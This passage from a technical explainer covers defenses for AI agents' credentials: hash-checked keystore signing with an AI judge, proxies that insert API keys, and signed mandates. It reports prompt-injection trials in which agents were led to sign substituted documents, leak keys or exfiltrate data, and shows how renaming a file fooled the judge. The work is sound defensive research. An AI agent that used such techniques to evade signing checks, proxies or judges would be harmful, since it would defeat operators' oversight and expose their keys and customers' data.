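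Hardy's own solution is a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. Users would give the compiler a capability for their output file instead of a name, and a user without access to the billing file could not give it one for that file. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities are fundamentally different from ordinary access control.

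A keystore that serves an agent is in much the same position as the compiler. Its owner has authorized it to sign, and the agent's requests may reflect text from a stranger. PKCS#11, the usual standard for keystores, does not address this problem. According to the usage guide from OASIS, which maintains the standard, a logged-in user may perform any operation the keystore supports.

### Two commits and five layers

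Sambrook and Sovio explain their design with two versions of one task. In variant A, the operator asks a coding agent to find a bug, fix it and commit the result. Nobody knows what the fix will contain until the agent has written it. In variant B, the operator has already reviewed an exact patch and asks the agent only to apply and commit it, so the operator can compute the patch's hash before the agent starts.

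A request for a signature passes through five layers:

1. Identity. The operator registers the agent in advance, with a public key and a list of the tools it may use. An unregistered program cannot open a session.
2. Session. The agent performs a cryptographic handshake with a one-time key and receives a token. The token contains the user's exact request, a limit on the number of signatures and an expiry time. In the experiments these were 15 signatures and 300 seconds. Nobody can change the recorded request once the session has begun.
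3. Fixed checks. Ordinary code checks that the tool is on the agent's list and that the agent has signatures left. If the operator has recorded a hash, the code compares it with the hash of the document to be signed and rejects any difference in less than a millisecond. It also marks the session as tainted if the agent has fetched a web page.
4. AI judge. A second AI model compares the requested signature with the user's original request. It can approve, block or declare itself unsure. If it is unsure, if the session is tainted or if the operator recorded no hash, the request goes to a person.
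5. Hardware. The keystore signs and returns only the signature.

In variant B, a hidden instruction might lead the agent to submit a different patch, but that patch's hash would not match. The correct patch is signed without another request for approval. Variant A has no hash to compare, so a person has to approve the commit even if the judge has approved it.

In variant B, the operator records the hash before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written, and the agent's tools don't include the command for recording it. A hidden instruction can therefore change what the agent requests, but not the hash that the request is checked against. The hash also has the property Hardy wanted from a capability, since it identifies one document and permits a signature on that document only, whatever the file is called.

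Sambrook and Sovio suggest applying the same principle to payments by fixing the amount and recipient before an agent reads an invoice. The small firm could often do this because it knows the price and supplier when it places an order, though not for an unexpected repair bill.

A recorded hash does not show that the document is safe. If the operator overlooks a harmful line in the patch, the keystore will sign it. A person reviews the document before signing in variant B, although the paper describes the signing itself as needing no human interaction. The advantage is that the operator can review one document at a convenient time, before an attacker can influence the agent.

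### What the keystore achieved without the checks

The hidden instructions came from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection. Each was a message, supposedly from the user, that told the agent to do something else before its real task. Sambrook and Sovio combined three legitimate signing tasks with four attacker goals to make 12 scenarios. They ran each scenario four times on each of three models (gpt-oss-120b, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash), both with and without the five layers, for 144 trials in each condition.

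| Attacker's goal | Setup without the five layers | Successes without them | Successes with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get a different document signed | Keystore with no checks | 16 of 72 | 0 of 72 |
| Get a document signed before the real task | Keystore with no checks | 2 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Obtain the private key | Key in a readable file | 8 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| All goals | | 26 of 144 (18.1%) | 0 of 144 |

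The 18.1% therefore combines two different comparisons. In the trials where the attacker wanted the key, moving it from a file to a keystore was enough to prevent the theft, because the agent had no file to read. In the other trials, the key was in the keystore throughout, but attackers still obtained signatures in 18 of 108 attempts (16.7%), and stopping them required the checks.

The keystore in these trials was SoftHSM, a program that imitates a hardware keystore. Sambrook and Sovio separately confirmed that their software works with a TPM, a security chip found in many computers, but they did not repeat the attacks on it. Using an emulator makes little difference to the signature results, since the document checks do not depend on the type of keystore. It matters more for key theft, because an emulator's keys are in the computer's own memory. The trials showed that an agent could not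 get the key by reading a file, since there was no key file, but they did not test whether the key would be safe from malware.

The baseline also depends heavily on the choice of models. All of them were told to obey every user and tool message, which separated the effect of the checks from the models' own caution but made the attacks easier. Qwen signed the wrong document in 11 of 24 trials and never revealed the key, while DeepSeek signed the wrong document once and revealed the key in 6 of 12 trials. Sambrook and Sovio excluded a fourth model, Minimax-M27, because only one of 48 attacks on it succeeded. Including it would have lowered the baseline to 14.1%.

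Attack success rates vary even more across other agents. Anthropic commissioned a test of 72 injection scenarios in July 2026. Without additional safeguards, the attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.09% of the time, on average, against Anthropic's latest models. Anthropic has an interest in that comparison, but the difference is still a reason not to treat 18.1% as a general rate for AI agents.

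### From zero successes to an upper bound of 2.6%

The true rate may be above zero even with no successes in 144 trials. Sambrook and Sovio use the Wilson interval to give a 95% upper bound of 2.6%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) describes this interval as more reliable for small samples than the usual approximation.

Let p be the true success rate, q the observed rate and n the number of trials. If the trials are independent, q varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). The interval contains every value of p that is within 1.96 standard deviations of q, so its ends satisfy

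(p − q)² = 1.96² · p(1 − p)/n

When q = 0, one solution is p = 0. To find the other, divide both sides by p and use 1.96² ≈ 3.84:

p = 3.84(1 − p)/n, so p = 3.84/(n + 3.84)

With n = 144, this gives 3.84/147.84, or 2.6%.

However, the trials were not independent. In *evalci*, which describes software for analyzing AI evaluations, Chandrahas (2026) warns that treating repeated runs of one question as separate observations understates the error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found cases where the correct standard error was more than three times the naive one. Sambrook and Sovio ran each scenario four times per model with the models' randomness set to zero, so the four runs were probably very similar. Counting each combination of scenario and model once gives n = 36 and an upper bound of 9.6%.

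The 2.6% is also not a bound on how often the hash check fails, because the check can fail only when an agent requests a signature on the wrong document. If the protected agents did this about as often as the unprotected ones, the check faced only about 18 such requests. *Bounded Loops* (2026), which uses the same formula to evaluate a different kind of check on agents, had to correct an earlier version whose n included cases that could not have failed.

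A different document has a different hash for all practical purposes, so the code will reject it if the comparison works. The case for the hash check therefore does not rest on statistics, and the trials are useful mainly as evidence that Sambrook and Sovio connected the parts correctly. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, draws this distinction about a similar experiment, in which a monitor outside the model rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records. Leong calls this a test of correct functioning, not an estimate of how well the monitor would resist attackers who adapt to it.

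Sambrook and Sovio also attacked the session layer directly, without an AI model. They tried four attacks 20 times each: reusing an old handshake, altering a token, overwriting the user's recorded request and exceeding the signature limit. All 80 attempts failed.

### Instructions hidden in tool descriptions

An attacker can also hide instructions in a tool's description. Agents read these descriptions to learn what their tools do, and a malicious or compromised tool server can put any text in them. The attacks in MCPTox, a public collection of this kind, target general tools for files, web pages and email. They succeeded against the three models in 36.7% to 48.3% of trials. When Sambrook and Sovio rewrote them for signing tools, the success rates fell to between 3.1% and 9.4%.

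They therefore wrote three stronger attacks of their own, each meant to redirect a signature to a document of the attacker's choice. Qwen resisted all three in the trials with a recorded hash, so the table covers only the other two models, and its last row covers only gpt-oss.

| Protection | User's request | Substituted document | Successes without protection | Successes with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
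| Recorded hash | Sign contract.txt | appendix_b.txt | 17 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Referral to a person | Sign whatever needs signing | appendix_b.txt | 56 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| AI judge alone | Sign contract.txt | appendix_b.txt | 54 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| AI judge alone | Sign contract.txt | contract_v2_final_approved.txt | 45 of 60 | 44 of 60 |
| AI judge alone | No document named | appendix_b.txt | 19 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

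The recorded hash worked as well here as it had against instructions hidden in documents. The check covers only the document that reaches the keystore, so how the attacker influenced the agent does not matter.

### Referrals that nobody answered

The result of zero successful attacks with referral to a person is much weaker evidence, because no person took part. The system held each request until it timed out, then counted it as rejected. The judge had approved all 264 signing requests in these trials, so the attacks failed only because nobody answered.

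The test program approved referrals automatically in the tests with legitimate tasks, but nobody answered them in the attack trials, so every attack was stopped. Automatic approval would have let the false requests through too. With real people, the result would depend on how many false requests they noticed, which the experiment did not measure. The prototype also does not limit how many requests it sends them, so approval fatigue could make the result worse.

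Sambrook and Sovio acknowledge that in this situation their system asks a person for approval about as often as a plain hardware key that requires it for everything. Their system helps mainly with tasks like variant B.

### The judge and the renamed contract

When the attacker's document was called budget_leak.txt, the judge reduced the attack's success rate from 78.3% to zero. This is weak evidence that the judge could detect substitutions by itself, because its instructions told it to block names containing words such as "leak". The trials in which the user asked for contract.txt and the attacker substituted appendix_b.txt were a fairer test, and the judge blocked the substitution every time.

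Sambrook and Sovio then renamed the substitute file to contract_v2_final_approved.txt. The judge approved it in all 60 trials, and the agents obtained the false signature in 44 of them, about as often as with no protection. By the formula above, 0 blocks in 60 trials is consistent with a true blocking rate of up to 6%, which would still be too low to be useful.

The judge received the user's request, the name of the tool, the key, the file's name and size, the beginning of the file's hash and any taint marks. Sambrook and Sovio withheld the document's text and the agent's explanations so that an attacker could not use them to persuade the judge. But the agent chose the file name, and an attacker could influence the agent. The judge was therefore relying on names, which Hardy had rejected as a basis for protection in 1988. When the user named no document, the judge had nothing to compare the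 file name with.

Anthropic made a similar choice for Claude Code's auto mode. Its judge receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. When Anthropic tried including them, the judge became worse at recognizing actions the user had not authorized. Without them, however, the judge cannot check where a detail came from. If an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the judge cannot distinguish a name the agent looked up from one it made up.

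*Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a judge that does receive this information. For each value in a request, such as an account number, the judge is given the value's origin and a short excerpt of any untrusted source, marked as data, not instructions. It allows a value from the ordinary content of an email but blocks one from a passage that gives instructions. This could help with the small firm's invoices, where the agent has to get the account number from somewhere, but the excerpts also expose the judge to the attacker's text.

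Sambrook and Sovio's judge was a small model that runs on an inexpensive graphics card, and a better model might have detected that the name of the user's contract.txt had become longer. But evidence from a different task suggests that a judge's information can matter more than its ability. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 30 runs in which an agent leaked information through actions that looked acceptable one at a time. Eight models blocked nothing, and the ninth intervened in three runs. When the same models could compare two complete runs, eight flagged all 30 cases and the other flagged 17.

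Sambrook and Sovio do not rely on the judge for security. They keep it because it can block clumsy attacks without disturbing a person, and they say operators could remove it to save about a second per request. That is reasonable as long as the referrals stay switched on, because the judge alone would give poor protection.

### Why a list of permitted tools is not enough

The third layer's list of permitted tools did not stop the false signatures either. It included the signing tool because the agents' job was to sign documents, and an attacker needed no other tool.

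Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, found the same weakness in software that companies use to build agents. He examined the public code of LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for payment agents. All of them let a developer choose which tools an agent can use, but by default none checks the values in a request against a policy before carrying it out. They may check an account number's format, for example, but not whether the company has any reason to pay that account.

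In his demonstration, an agent has a tool for changing the account that receives a merchant's income. The agent requests a change to an attacker's account, and LangChain carries it out in a simulated payment system. This default is risky, but developers can add their own checks, so it isn't a flaw in every product built with LangChain.

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, checks each request before it reaches the tool. The tool must be on the operator's list, the operator must have approved any restricted values, such as account numbers, and payments must be below a limit. Actions with outside effects may also need a unique key, which prevents accidental repetition. ScopeGate refuses everything else, including any request that causes an error.

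ScopeGate refused the change of account in the demonstration. It also stopped all 48 prepared attempts to get around it and all 29 unauthorized requests from an AI model that learned from earlier refusals. It allowed all 10 legitimate requests. These were small tests by the designer. One of them exposed a mistake in an earlier version, which had accepted a payment whose amount was not a number. Mellafe Zuvic describes the results as limited to the attacks he tried.

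He insists that no part of the policy may come from an AI model, even indirectly. If an agent could add accounts to the approved list, a hidden instruction could make it add the attacker's account and then request the payment. Sambrook and Sovio follow the same rule by denying the agent access to the command for recording hashes.

His explanation of the problem's origin is less accurate. He writes that confused deputies arise when authority and designation (naming a thing) are "conflated". Hardy blamed their separation. The user gave the compiler the file's name, while Tymshare had given it permission to write to that file. Hardy's capabilities deliberately join the two and have little in common with the tool lists that Mellafe Zuvic calls capability gates.

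ScopeGate would refuse to pay the false 4,800-euro invoice if the money were going to an account the firm had not approved. It would still allow a payment under the ceiling to an approved supplier the firm owed nothing. Leong measured a similar gap. His monitor never let an agent delete files outside the area its token covered, but in 31 of 42 trials an agent with a valid token deleted files inside that area after another program asked it to. A hash recorded in advance is stricter because it permits only one result, but the operator has to know that result beforehand.

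### Legitimate work and delays

The checks blocked no legitimate requests. Sambrook and Sovio gave each model four ordinary signing tasks, with and without protection, and report that all 20 attempted tasks succeeded. gpt-oss did not attempt two of the tasks in either setup. Only 10 of the 20 ran with protection, so the 95% lower bound on the success rate with the checks in place is about 72%, not the 83.9% in the paper. Two of the 10 also depended on automatic approval of a referral.

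The delays would hardly matter to one person signing a few documents a day. On the emulator, a request took about 10 milliseconds without the judge and 1.1 seconds with it. On the TPM, the figures were about 0.35 and 1.4 seconds. The system slows down considerably when many agents use it at once:

| Setup | Average delay, 1 agent | Average delay, 20 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Emulator, no judge | 0.05 seconds | 0.17 seconds |
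| Emulator with judge | 0.6 seconds | 23.6 seconds |
| TPM, no judge | 1.3 seconds | 31.1 seconds |

The single-agent figures in the table differ from the ones above because they come from separate runs. The judge handled less than one request per second, regardless of how many agents were waiting. With 20 agents on the TPM, 67 of 100 requests failed, nearly always because the session had expired or run out of permitted signatures before the slow chip got to the request. Sambrook and Sovio recommend the system only for infrequent, valuable signatures, such as those on code and certified documents.

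### A real coding agent

The two commit variants mainly illustrate the design, because most of the trials involved signing text files such as contract.txt, and the paper gives no separate results for commits. The prototype's commit tool also signs a simplified record of the code and the message, not the complete object that git checks, so git would not yet accept its signatures.

The test agents could list keys, read files, fetch web pages and request signatures, but they had no tool for writing files, which a coding agent needs to fix a bug. Sambrook and Sovio acknowledge that their taint marks do not follow text into a file, so text from a web page would lose its mark if an agent saved it and read it back. They leave a solution to future work.

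Most coding agents can also run commands, so it is important to keep the keystore out of their direct reach. Git can be configured to use a keystore through the ordinary SSH software, and these signatures skip the first four layers. If the agent's protected key were available this way, the agent could get a signature without any check by running an ordinary commit command. Sambrook and Sovio therefore tell operators to use separate keys for people and agents, and to keep this Git configuration off any machine an agent can reach.

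### What survives if the host falls

Sambrook and Sovio exclude physical attacks on the keystore and a compromised operating system kernel, the core software that controls everything else on the machine. The kernel exclusion is large because the identity, session, fixed-check and judge layers are all ordinary software on the host. An attacker who controls the kernel could change that software, record a false hash or answer a referral in the operator's name.

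The key should stay secret if it is in real hardware configured not to export it. OASIS warns that malicious software on the host may capture the PIN that unlocks a keystore and alter the commands sent to it, but says that neither attack exposes a key marked as sensitive. The earlier attacks that combined PKCS#11 commands are a reason to test this protection on the particular device. With SoftHSM, the attacker could take the key from the host's memory.

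An attacker with this much control could therefore obtain signatures on anything while that control lasted, as the Binance thieves did. Unlike a hardware wallet, a TPM has no screen or button of its own that would give the operator a last chance to refuse a signature.

Once the operator removed the attacker and changed the PIN, the attacker could make no new signatures, and the operator might not need a new key. But the false signatures would remain valid until the operator found and disowned them. The operator would naturally look for them in the system's signing log, but the prototype keeps that log on the same host, with no protection against tampering.

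## Proxies that insert API keys an agent never sees

Most credentials that agents use are API keys. Unlike the private key in a keystore, an API key has to be sent to the service with each request, so a hardware wallet would have to release it. Some newer tokens work only together with a private key, so a copied token is useless on its own, but ordinary API keys have no such protection.

Several companies therefore put a proxy between the agent and the internet. A proxy is a program that receives another program's network traffic and passes it on. The agent puts a placeholder in each request, and the proxy replaces it with the real key before forwarding the request. Like a hardware signer, the proxy keeps the key outside the agent, but it usually adds the key to the request instead of using it to sign.

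### One request to Stripe

Suppose the small firm takes card payments through Stripe and has an agent that answers customers' questions about their charges. The agent needs the firm's Stripe key, which can also issue refunds. The steps below mostly follow Varlock's *Credential proxy*, the documentation for a tool for developers' own computers. The certificate details come from Infisical, which makes software for storing secrets.

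1. Setup. The operator stores the real key where the proxy can read it and ties it to one destination, api.stripe.com.
2. Launch. A wrapper program starts the agent and gives it a placeholder, "sk_test_" followed by zeros, in the environment variable where it would normally find the key. The placeholder looks like a real key because Stripe's software library checks the format before it sends anything. The wrapper also sets variables that direct the agent's web traffic to the proxy.
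3. Request. The agent asks for a list of charges and puts the placeholder in the request's header.
4. Interception. TLS encryption normally prevents anyone between the agent and Stripe from reading the request. Programs rely on certificates, which are signed statements that a public key belongs to a particular website, and they accept any certificate whose signer they trust. The wrapper has made the agent's programs trust a local signer. The proxy can therefore present its own certificate for api.stripe.com, end the encrypted connection and read the request.
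5. Matching. The proxy compares the destination with its rules. If nothing matches, it does not insert a key.
6. Insertion. The proxy opens a second encrypted connection, checks Stripe's genuine certificate, swaps the placeholder for the real key and forwards the request.
7. Response. Stripe answers as usual, and the proxy returns the answer to the agent.

If a hidden instruction leads the agent to send its key to an attacker, the attacker receives a row of zeros.

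The fourth step creates a new secret to protect, the local signer's private key. Anyone who has it can impersonate any website to the agent. In shared installations, Infisical keeps this key on its own server and gives the proxy only an intermediate certificate, which expires after seven days.

### Where the key is and whether the agent can avoid the proxy

Docker runs each agent in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own operating system kernel. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, the real keys stay in the host's keychain. On Linux machines without a keychain, they go into an ordinary file that any program with read permission can copy. Docker acknowledges that the agent has full control inside the virtual machine, but its *Local policy* describes the proxy on the host as the only way for traffic to leave.

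NVIDIA's OpenShell also runs agents in sandboxes, and stores the keys in its gateway, a separate service outside the sandbox. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* explains that an agent cannot escape the proxy by ignoring the proxy variables, because the sandbox has no other route to the internet. On Kubernetes, a system for running containers on many machines, blocking other routes depends on a network plugin that the operator has to supply and check.

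Infisical's Agent Proxy has a standalone form and a local form. The standalone form runs on its own machine and fetches keys into memory, and the agent's account has no permission to read them. A program can bypass this proxy by ignoring the proxy variables. The local form runs on the user's computer, where Infisical relies on an operating system sandbox to keep the agent away from the keys. Infisical has since deprecated Agent Proxy in favor of a similar product, Agent Vault, though existing setups still work.

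| Product | Location of the real key | Can the agent's traffic avoid the proxy? | Destinations with no rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker Sandboxes | Host's keychain, or a file on some Linux hosts | No, apart from non-web traffic that the operator allows | Depends on the chosen preset |
| NVIDIA OpenShell | Gateway outside the sandbox | No, if the network restrictions work | Blocked |
| Infisical, standalone | Memory of a proxy on another machine | Yes, unless a firewall or sandbox prevents it | Allowed, without a key |
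| Infisical, local | Memory of a proxy on the same computer | Not while the full sandbox is active | Allowed, without a key |

An agent that bypasses the proxy does not get the key, because it has only the placeholder. But it can send other data out without the proxy recording or blocking it.

Each product also allows setups that remove the protection. For example, a Docker configuration can pass a real login token into the sandbox. Infisical's standalone version refuses to start an agent whose account could read a protected key directly, but the operator can override this.

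A few credentials are signing keys, and for those the proxy can work more like a hardware wallet. Amazon's cloud service expects a signature on each request, and NVIDIA's *Providers* describes how OpenShell's proxy signs these requests itself. Docker gives sandboxes access to the host's SSH agent, a small program that signs with the user's SSH keys and is unrelated to AI agents. Code in the sandbox can request signatures but cannot copy a key. Infisical's local sandbox removes access to the SSH agent because a program could use it to log in as the user without reading a key file.

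### Keys or placeholders in OpenShell's environment variables

NVIDIA has described OpenShell's handling of keys in conflicting ways. According to an early preview of NVIDIA's documentation, *Manage Providers and Credentials*, the sandbox "receives all credentials" at runtime. The preview includes a table of the environment variables involved but does not mention placeholders.

NVIDIA's *What is the best way to manage API keys for AI agents* (2026, last updated March 18) states that the agent receives credentials as environment variables, but that agent code never handles the real values. Both can be true only if the variables contain something other than the real keys. NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox injects credentials at the gateway level* (2026, last updated June 11) also states that agents never see real keys, but it describes the mechanism only for requests to AI models. Those requests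 go through a router that removes any credential the sandbox supplied and adds the real one.

According to NVIDIA's current documentation, OpenShell replaces each credential with a placeholder in the agent's environment, and the proxy swaps in the real credential when a request leaves. The earlier descriptions may reflect an older design that exposed keys, or may just be imprecise. Someone running an old version can check whether it exposes keys by looking at the credential's environment variable inside the sandbox.

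An earlier edition of NVIDIA's *Providers v2* listed limits on which requests could receive a credential as future work. Before those limits were added, the proxy could presumably have replaced a placeholder with a GitHub token in a request to any site the agent was allowed to reach. OpenShell now checks that the network policy allows the program and the destination, and separately that the credential's settings cover the host, port and path. If the agent sends its GitHub placeholder to another permitted site, the proxy refuses the request.

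### Sixteen tests of one company's vault

On September 27, 2026, Kenney and colleagues at Corvic AI tested their company's product of this kind, Corvic Security Vault. Code running for an agent receives only the name of a connector, a stored record that pairs a credential with one host. The vault adds the credential to requests for that host, so the code does not need a placeholder.

The researchers ran two experiments inside the product's sandbox, each with one connector, and fixed the expected result of every test in advance. One connector was for GitHub and the other for FRED, an economic data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. All 16 scored tests gave the expected result. The main findings were:

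- GitHub treated a request as authenticated although the code that sent it contained no credential.
- The sandbox's 20 environment variables contained nothing that looked like a key, and none of 12 common credential files existed.
- Three echo services, which send back whatever request they receive, returned no key.
- OpenAI's API rejected requests as unauthenticated, including while the GitHub connector was active.
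- Two addresses from which cloud servers can usually obtain credentials did not respond within six seconds.

The successful GitHub request is essential, because a vault that never inserted any key would have passed most of the other tests. In the FRED experiment, FRED rejected the request because it expects the key in the web address and the connector's settings put it in a header. That experiment therefore does not show that the vault inserted a key at all. The evidence that keys do not reach the wrong site comes mainly from the GitHub experiment, which used two echo services and one unrelated API.

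Kenney and colleagues scored each connector's functionality and security separately, so the FRED failure is not among the 16 results. They report it as a warning that storing keys centrally does not ensure that they are configured correctly.

They also warn against reading 16 out of 16 as a success rate, since they chose the tests by hand and did not repeat them. They did not test redirects, token renewal, browser tools or a permitted service that an attacker had taken over.

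Kenney and colleagues rated eight threats on a scale up to 25, with and without the vault. The score for a key pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4. Prompt injection through content the agent reads fell only from 25 to 12, and an overly powerful credential from 20 to 15. These scores are the team's judgments of its own product, not measurements. The small reductions are still credible, because the vault does not change what a credential can do at the service. They suggest running an established prompt injection benchmark against such a vault, which would measure the remaining risk directly.

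### Services that return the key

The echo services in that study were sites that should never have received a key. A site that is supposed to receive the key can also send it back, for instance in an error message that repeats the request's headers. The agent would then see the real key in the reply. Varlock considers this rare but advises operators to assume that an agent can recover the key from any permitted host that sends it back.

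Varlock and Docker both search responses for the key and mask it, but they differ on responses they cannot check. Varlock looks for exact copies of the key in uncompressed text of up to two megabytes and passes everything else to the agent unsearched. The agent can influence whether a response is searched by asking for a compressed reply.

Docker also recognizes several common encodings of the key, and it returns an error when a reply is partial or uses a compression format it does not support. Returning an error is safer, but it will break some legitimate downloads. Docker searches a reply only if it inserted a "custom" secret into the request. Custom secrets are an experimental feature for services Docker does not support by default. Neither product reliably catches a key that a service has split up or altered in an unexpected way, and OpenShell's proxy does not rewrite responses at all.

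Varlock's other advice, to tie a key only to hosts that the operator trusts not to return it, is more dependable. But the operator must know how a service behaves on every page the agent can reach, including error pages. Restricting the key to a few paths, as OpenShell allows, would leave fewer pages to check.

### Reading charges without issuing refunds

An agent can also do harm with a key at the site the key is meant for. Canyon Road, which makes a competing tool called AgentSH, cites api.stripe.com as a host where an acceptable request and a damaging one usually differ by "just a verb and a path".

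The verb is the request's method, such as GET for reading or POST for creating something. The path is the part of the address after the host name. In Stripe's API, GET /v1/charges lists charges, while POST /v1/refunds issues a refund. The firm could allow only GET requests to /v1/charges and the paths below it. If a customer's email contained a hidden instruction to refund 4,800 euros, the agent might send the request, but the proxy would block it.

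Docker can match a request's method, path and query parameters (the values after the question mark in a web address), and OpenShell's rules are similar. Infisical lets Agent Vault operators limit a service to certain methods and path prefixes. The table shows what the firm could express with method and path alone.

| What the firm wants | Can the rule express it? |
|---|---|
| Read charges, issue no refunds | Yes |
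| Read one particular charge | Yes, if the operator knows its number in advance |
| Read only the charges of the customer who wrote the email | No, the rule has no information about who wrote |
| Issue refunds of up to 50 euros | No, the amount is in the body of the request |
| Look up one charge per question, not ten thousand | No, every lookup has the same permitted form |

Firms will probably miss the refund limit most. Once a firm allows POST /v1/refunds, the agent can refund any amount. To enforce a limit, some component has to read the amount and compare it with a policy, as ScopeGate does, or show it to a person.

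Method and path rules also rely on a request's method and path to identify the operation. Services that use GraphQL, a query language for APIs, often receive every request at one address and read the operation from the body. For these services, NVIDIA recommends rules that match the operation's type, name and main fields instead.

A correct rule may also have no effect. OpenShell applies no method or path rules unless the operator selects a protocol to inspect. Even then, its default mode is "audit", which logs violations but forwards the requests, so the firm's customer would still receive a forbidden refund. NVIDIA recommends starting in "audit" to find mistakes in the rules, then switching to "enforce". OpenShell's built-in GitHub profile already enforces its rules.

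Kenney and colleagues recommend separate credentials for reading and writing. If the proxy's key could only read charges, Stripe would refuse the refund even if the proxy's rule contained a mistake. A proxy rule is most valuable for services that issue only a single key with full access.

### Customer data sent elsewhere

An agent that is allowed to read charges can also send them to someone else, and it may not need a key to do so. A hidden instruction could tell it to post the firm's payment records to an attacker's website. Varlock and Infisical's Agent Proxy would both allow this by default, because when a site has no rule, they let the request through without adding a key.

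Infisical defends the default by arguing that much of an agent's traffic, such as reading documentation or installing packages, is harmless and needs no key. Both products also have a stricter setting that refuses unlisted hosts, which Agent Vault calls "Access bundle hosts only". This suits an agent that only answers questions about charges, but a coding agent would need a much longer list of allowed hosts.

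OpenShell blocks unlisted sites from the start and can ask the operator to approve a new one. An approval lasts until the operator destroys the sandbox, so a careless one can leave a site open for a long time.

Blocking unlisted sites doesn't help if the attacker can receive data through a listed one. Docker warns that permission to reach a broad domain such as github.com covers everything on it, including content that strangers publish. An agent could put the payment records in a public GitHub project. Docker advises allowing only domains that the operator trusts with the data. OpenShell also limits which programs may contact each site, so an operator can let git reach GitHub while blocking a script. Neither measure would stop an agent whose job includes writing on GitHub from posting the records there.

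### A proxy on the attacker's machine

A proxy on the agent's own computer has a more basic weakness. Varlock says its proxy and the agent run as the same user. The proxy stops an agent from casually reading a key, but a determined agent can start a process outside the proxy's control and fetch the key from wherever Varlock gets it. Malware like the Nx script would have the same access. Varlock's countermeasure is to run the agent inside a sandbox, container or virtual machine.

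Infisical turns on such a sandbox by default for its local proxy. The agent can read most of the computer's files, but not the folders that usually hold credentials, and it cannot use the operating system's keychain. The wrapper also removes environment variables whose names contain words such as "TOKEN" or "PASSWORD".

This protection is not available everywhere. On some Linux machines, the sandbox cannot isolate the network, so Infisical warns the user and continues with weaker protection that lets programs ignore the proxy. On Windows, the local proxy runs only with the sandbox switched off.

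A sandbox also fails if the agent can change something that the host later runs. Docker can obtain a key by running a command on the host, and by default the agent can edit the project folder it shares with the host. If the command ran a script in that folder, the agent could rewrite the script. Docker therefore tells users to keep these scripts, and any code they load, outside every folder the agent can write to.

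Infisical recommends running a proxy that serves a team on a separate machine. An attacker who takes over the agent's computer then cannot read the keys from memory, but can still send requests with the token that identifies the agent to the proxy, the same weakness as at Binance. The token cannot fetch a key, and it works only for services the agent could already use. Infisical advises operators to let only the agents' machines connect to the proxy. After an operator revokes an agent's access, the proxy stops inserting keys for it within about a minute.

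A shared proxy may hold the keys of many agents, which makes it a more valuable target than any single agent. *CB4A* (2026), a draft internet standard for credential brokers, cites the LiteLLM attack as an example. It estimates that the attackers' campaign stole more than 300 gigabytes of compressed credentials and affected about 500,000 corporate identities.

Credentials that expire quickly reduce the damage from such a theft. OpenShell can obtain temporary Amazon credentials, and Infisical's *Agent Proxy* describes generating short-lived ones for databases and cloud services. If a service issues only permanent API keys, the proxy has to hold one.

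## Passkey-style keys and signed permissions for agents

A proxy that inserts API keys must still hold a token that works for anyone who copies it. In November 2026, Ganesan proposed replacing such tokens with signing keys. The design, Agent Authenticator, gives an agent a separate hardware key for each service, much as passkeys give a person a separate key for each website.

### How a passkey works

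W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), the web standard behind passkeys, describes registration and login. At registration, the user's phone, laptop or security key, which the standard calls an authenticator, generates a key pair, and the website stores the public key with the user's account. At each login, the website sends a random number, the user confirms with a fingerprint, PIN or touch, and the authenticator signs a response.

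The signature also covers the website's name, which the browser supplies. Suppose a bookkeeper follows a link in a fake email to a perfect copy of the bank's website. The bookkeeper might type a password there, but the browser looks for a passkey that matches the page's actual address and finds none. WorkOS, a company that makes login software, explains that an authenticator uses a key only for the site recorded when it created the key. A deceived user therefore cannot log in to the wrong site with a passkey.

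This protection works only if the browser tells the authenticator the correct site. In a discussion of the standard, Lundberg (2025), one of its editors, pointed out that malicious software in the browser's place could name a different site from the one the user had opened. The authenticator would then produce a signature for the named site, and the login there would succeed with no indication that anything was wrong.

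Agents cannot use passkeys as they are, because each use requires a person's gesture.

### The version for agents

In Ganesan's design, the agent is the AI model and every program it starts, and the design trusts none of them. Two pieces of ordinary software stand between the agent and its accounts:

- The runtime launches the agent and manages its network connections. Like a browser, it supplies the name of the service, which it reads from the live encrypted connection. A hidden instruction can change what the agent asks for, but not the name that goes into the signature.
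- The Agent Authenticator is a background program with its own privileges. It keeps the keys in secure hardware, such as a TPM chip, and checks each request before signing.

If a hidden instruction sends the agent to an attacker's server, the authenticator has no key for that server, and a signature made for one service is not valid at another.

A person sets the agent's limits in a mandate, a statement of what the agent's key may do. The mandate lists the permitted services and actions, the actions that need fresh approval each time, an expiry date and the minimum hardware protection for the key. The person signs it with an ordinary passkey. The software sends the passkey a hash of the mandate instead of the random number a website would send, so existing phones and security keys can sign mandates without changes.

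A drawback is that the passkey signs only the mandate's hash, so the person has to rely on other software to display the text. Ganesan allows that software to run on the agent's own computer or on the person's phone. The phone is much safer, because an attacker who controlled the computer could show one mandate and submit another, as the Bybit thieves did with a payment.

### One package release

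Suppose a developer's agent maintains a small package on npm, and npm has adopted the design.

1. Registration. The authenticator creates a key for npm in the laptop's TPM, with signed evidence that the key is in hardware. The developer's phone shows a draft mandate. It lets the agent read the package's data freely until the end of March, but requires approval for every release. The developer signs, and npm stores the agent's public key as a separate credential that the developer can revoke.
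2. Request. The agent fixes a bug and asks to publish version 2.4.1. The runtime connects to npm, which sends a random number.
3. Mandate check. The authenticator confirms that the mandate covers this service and action and has not expired.
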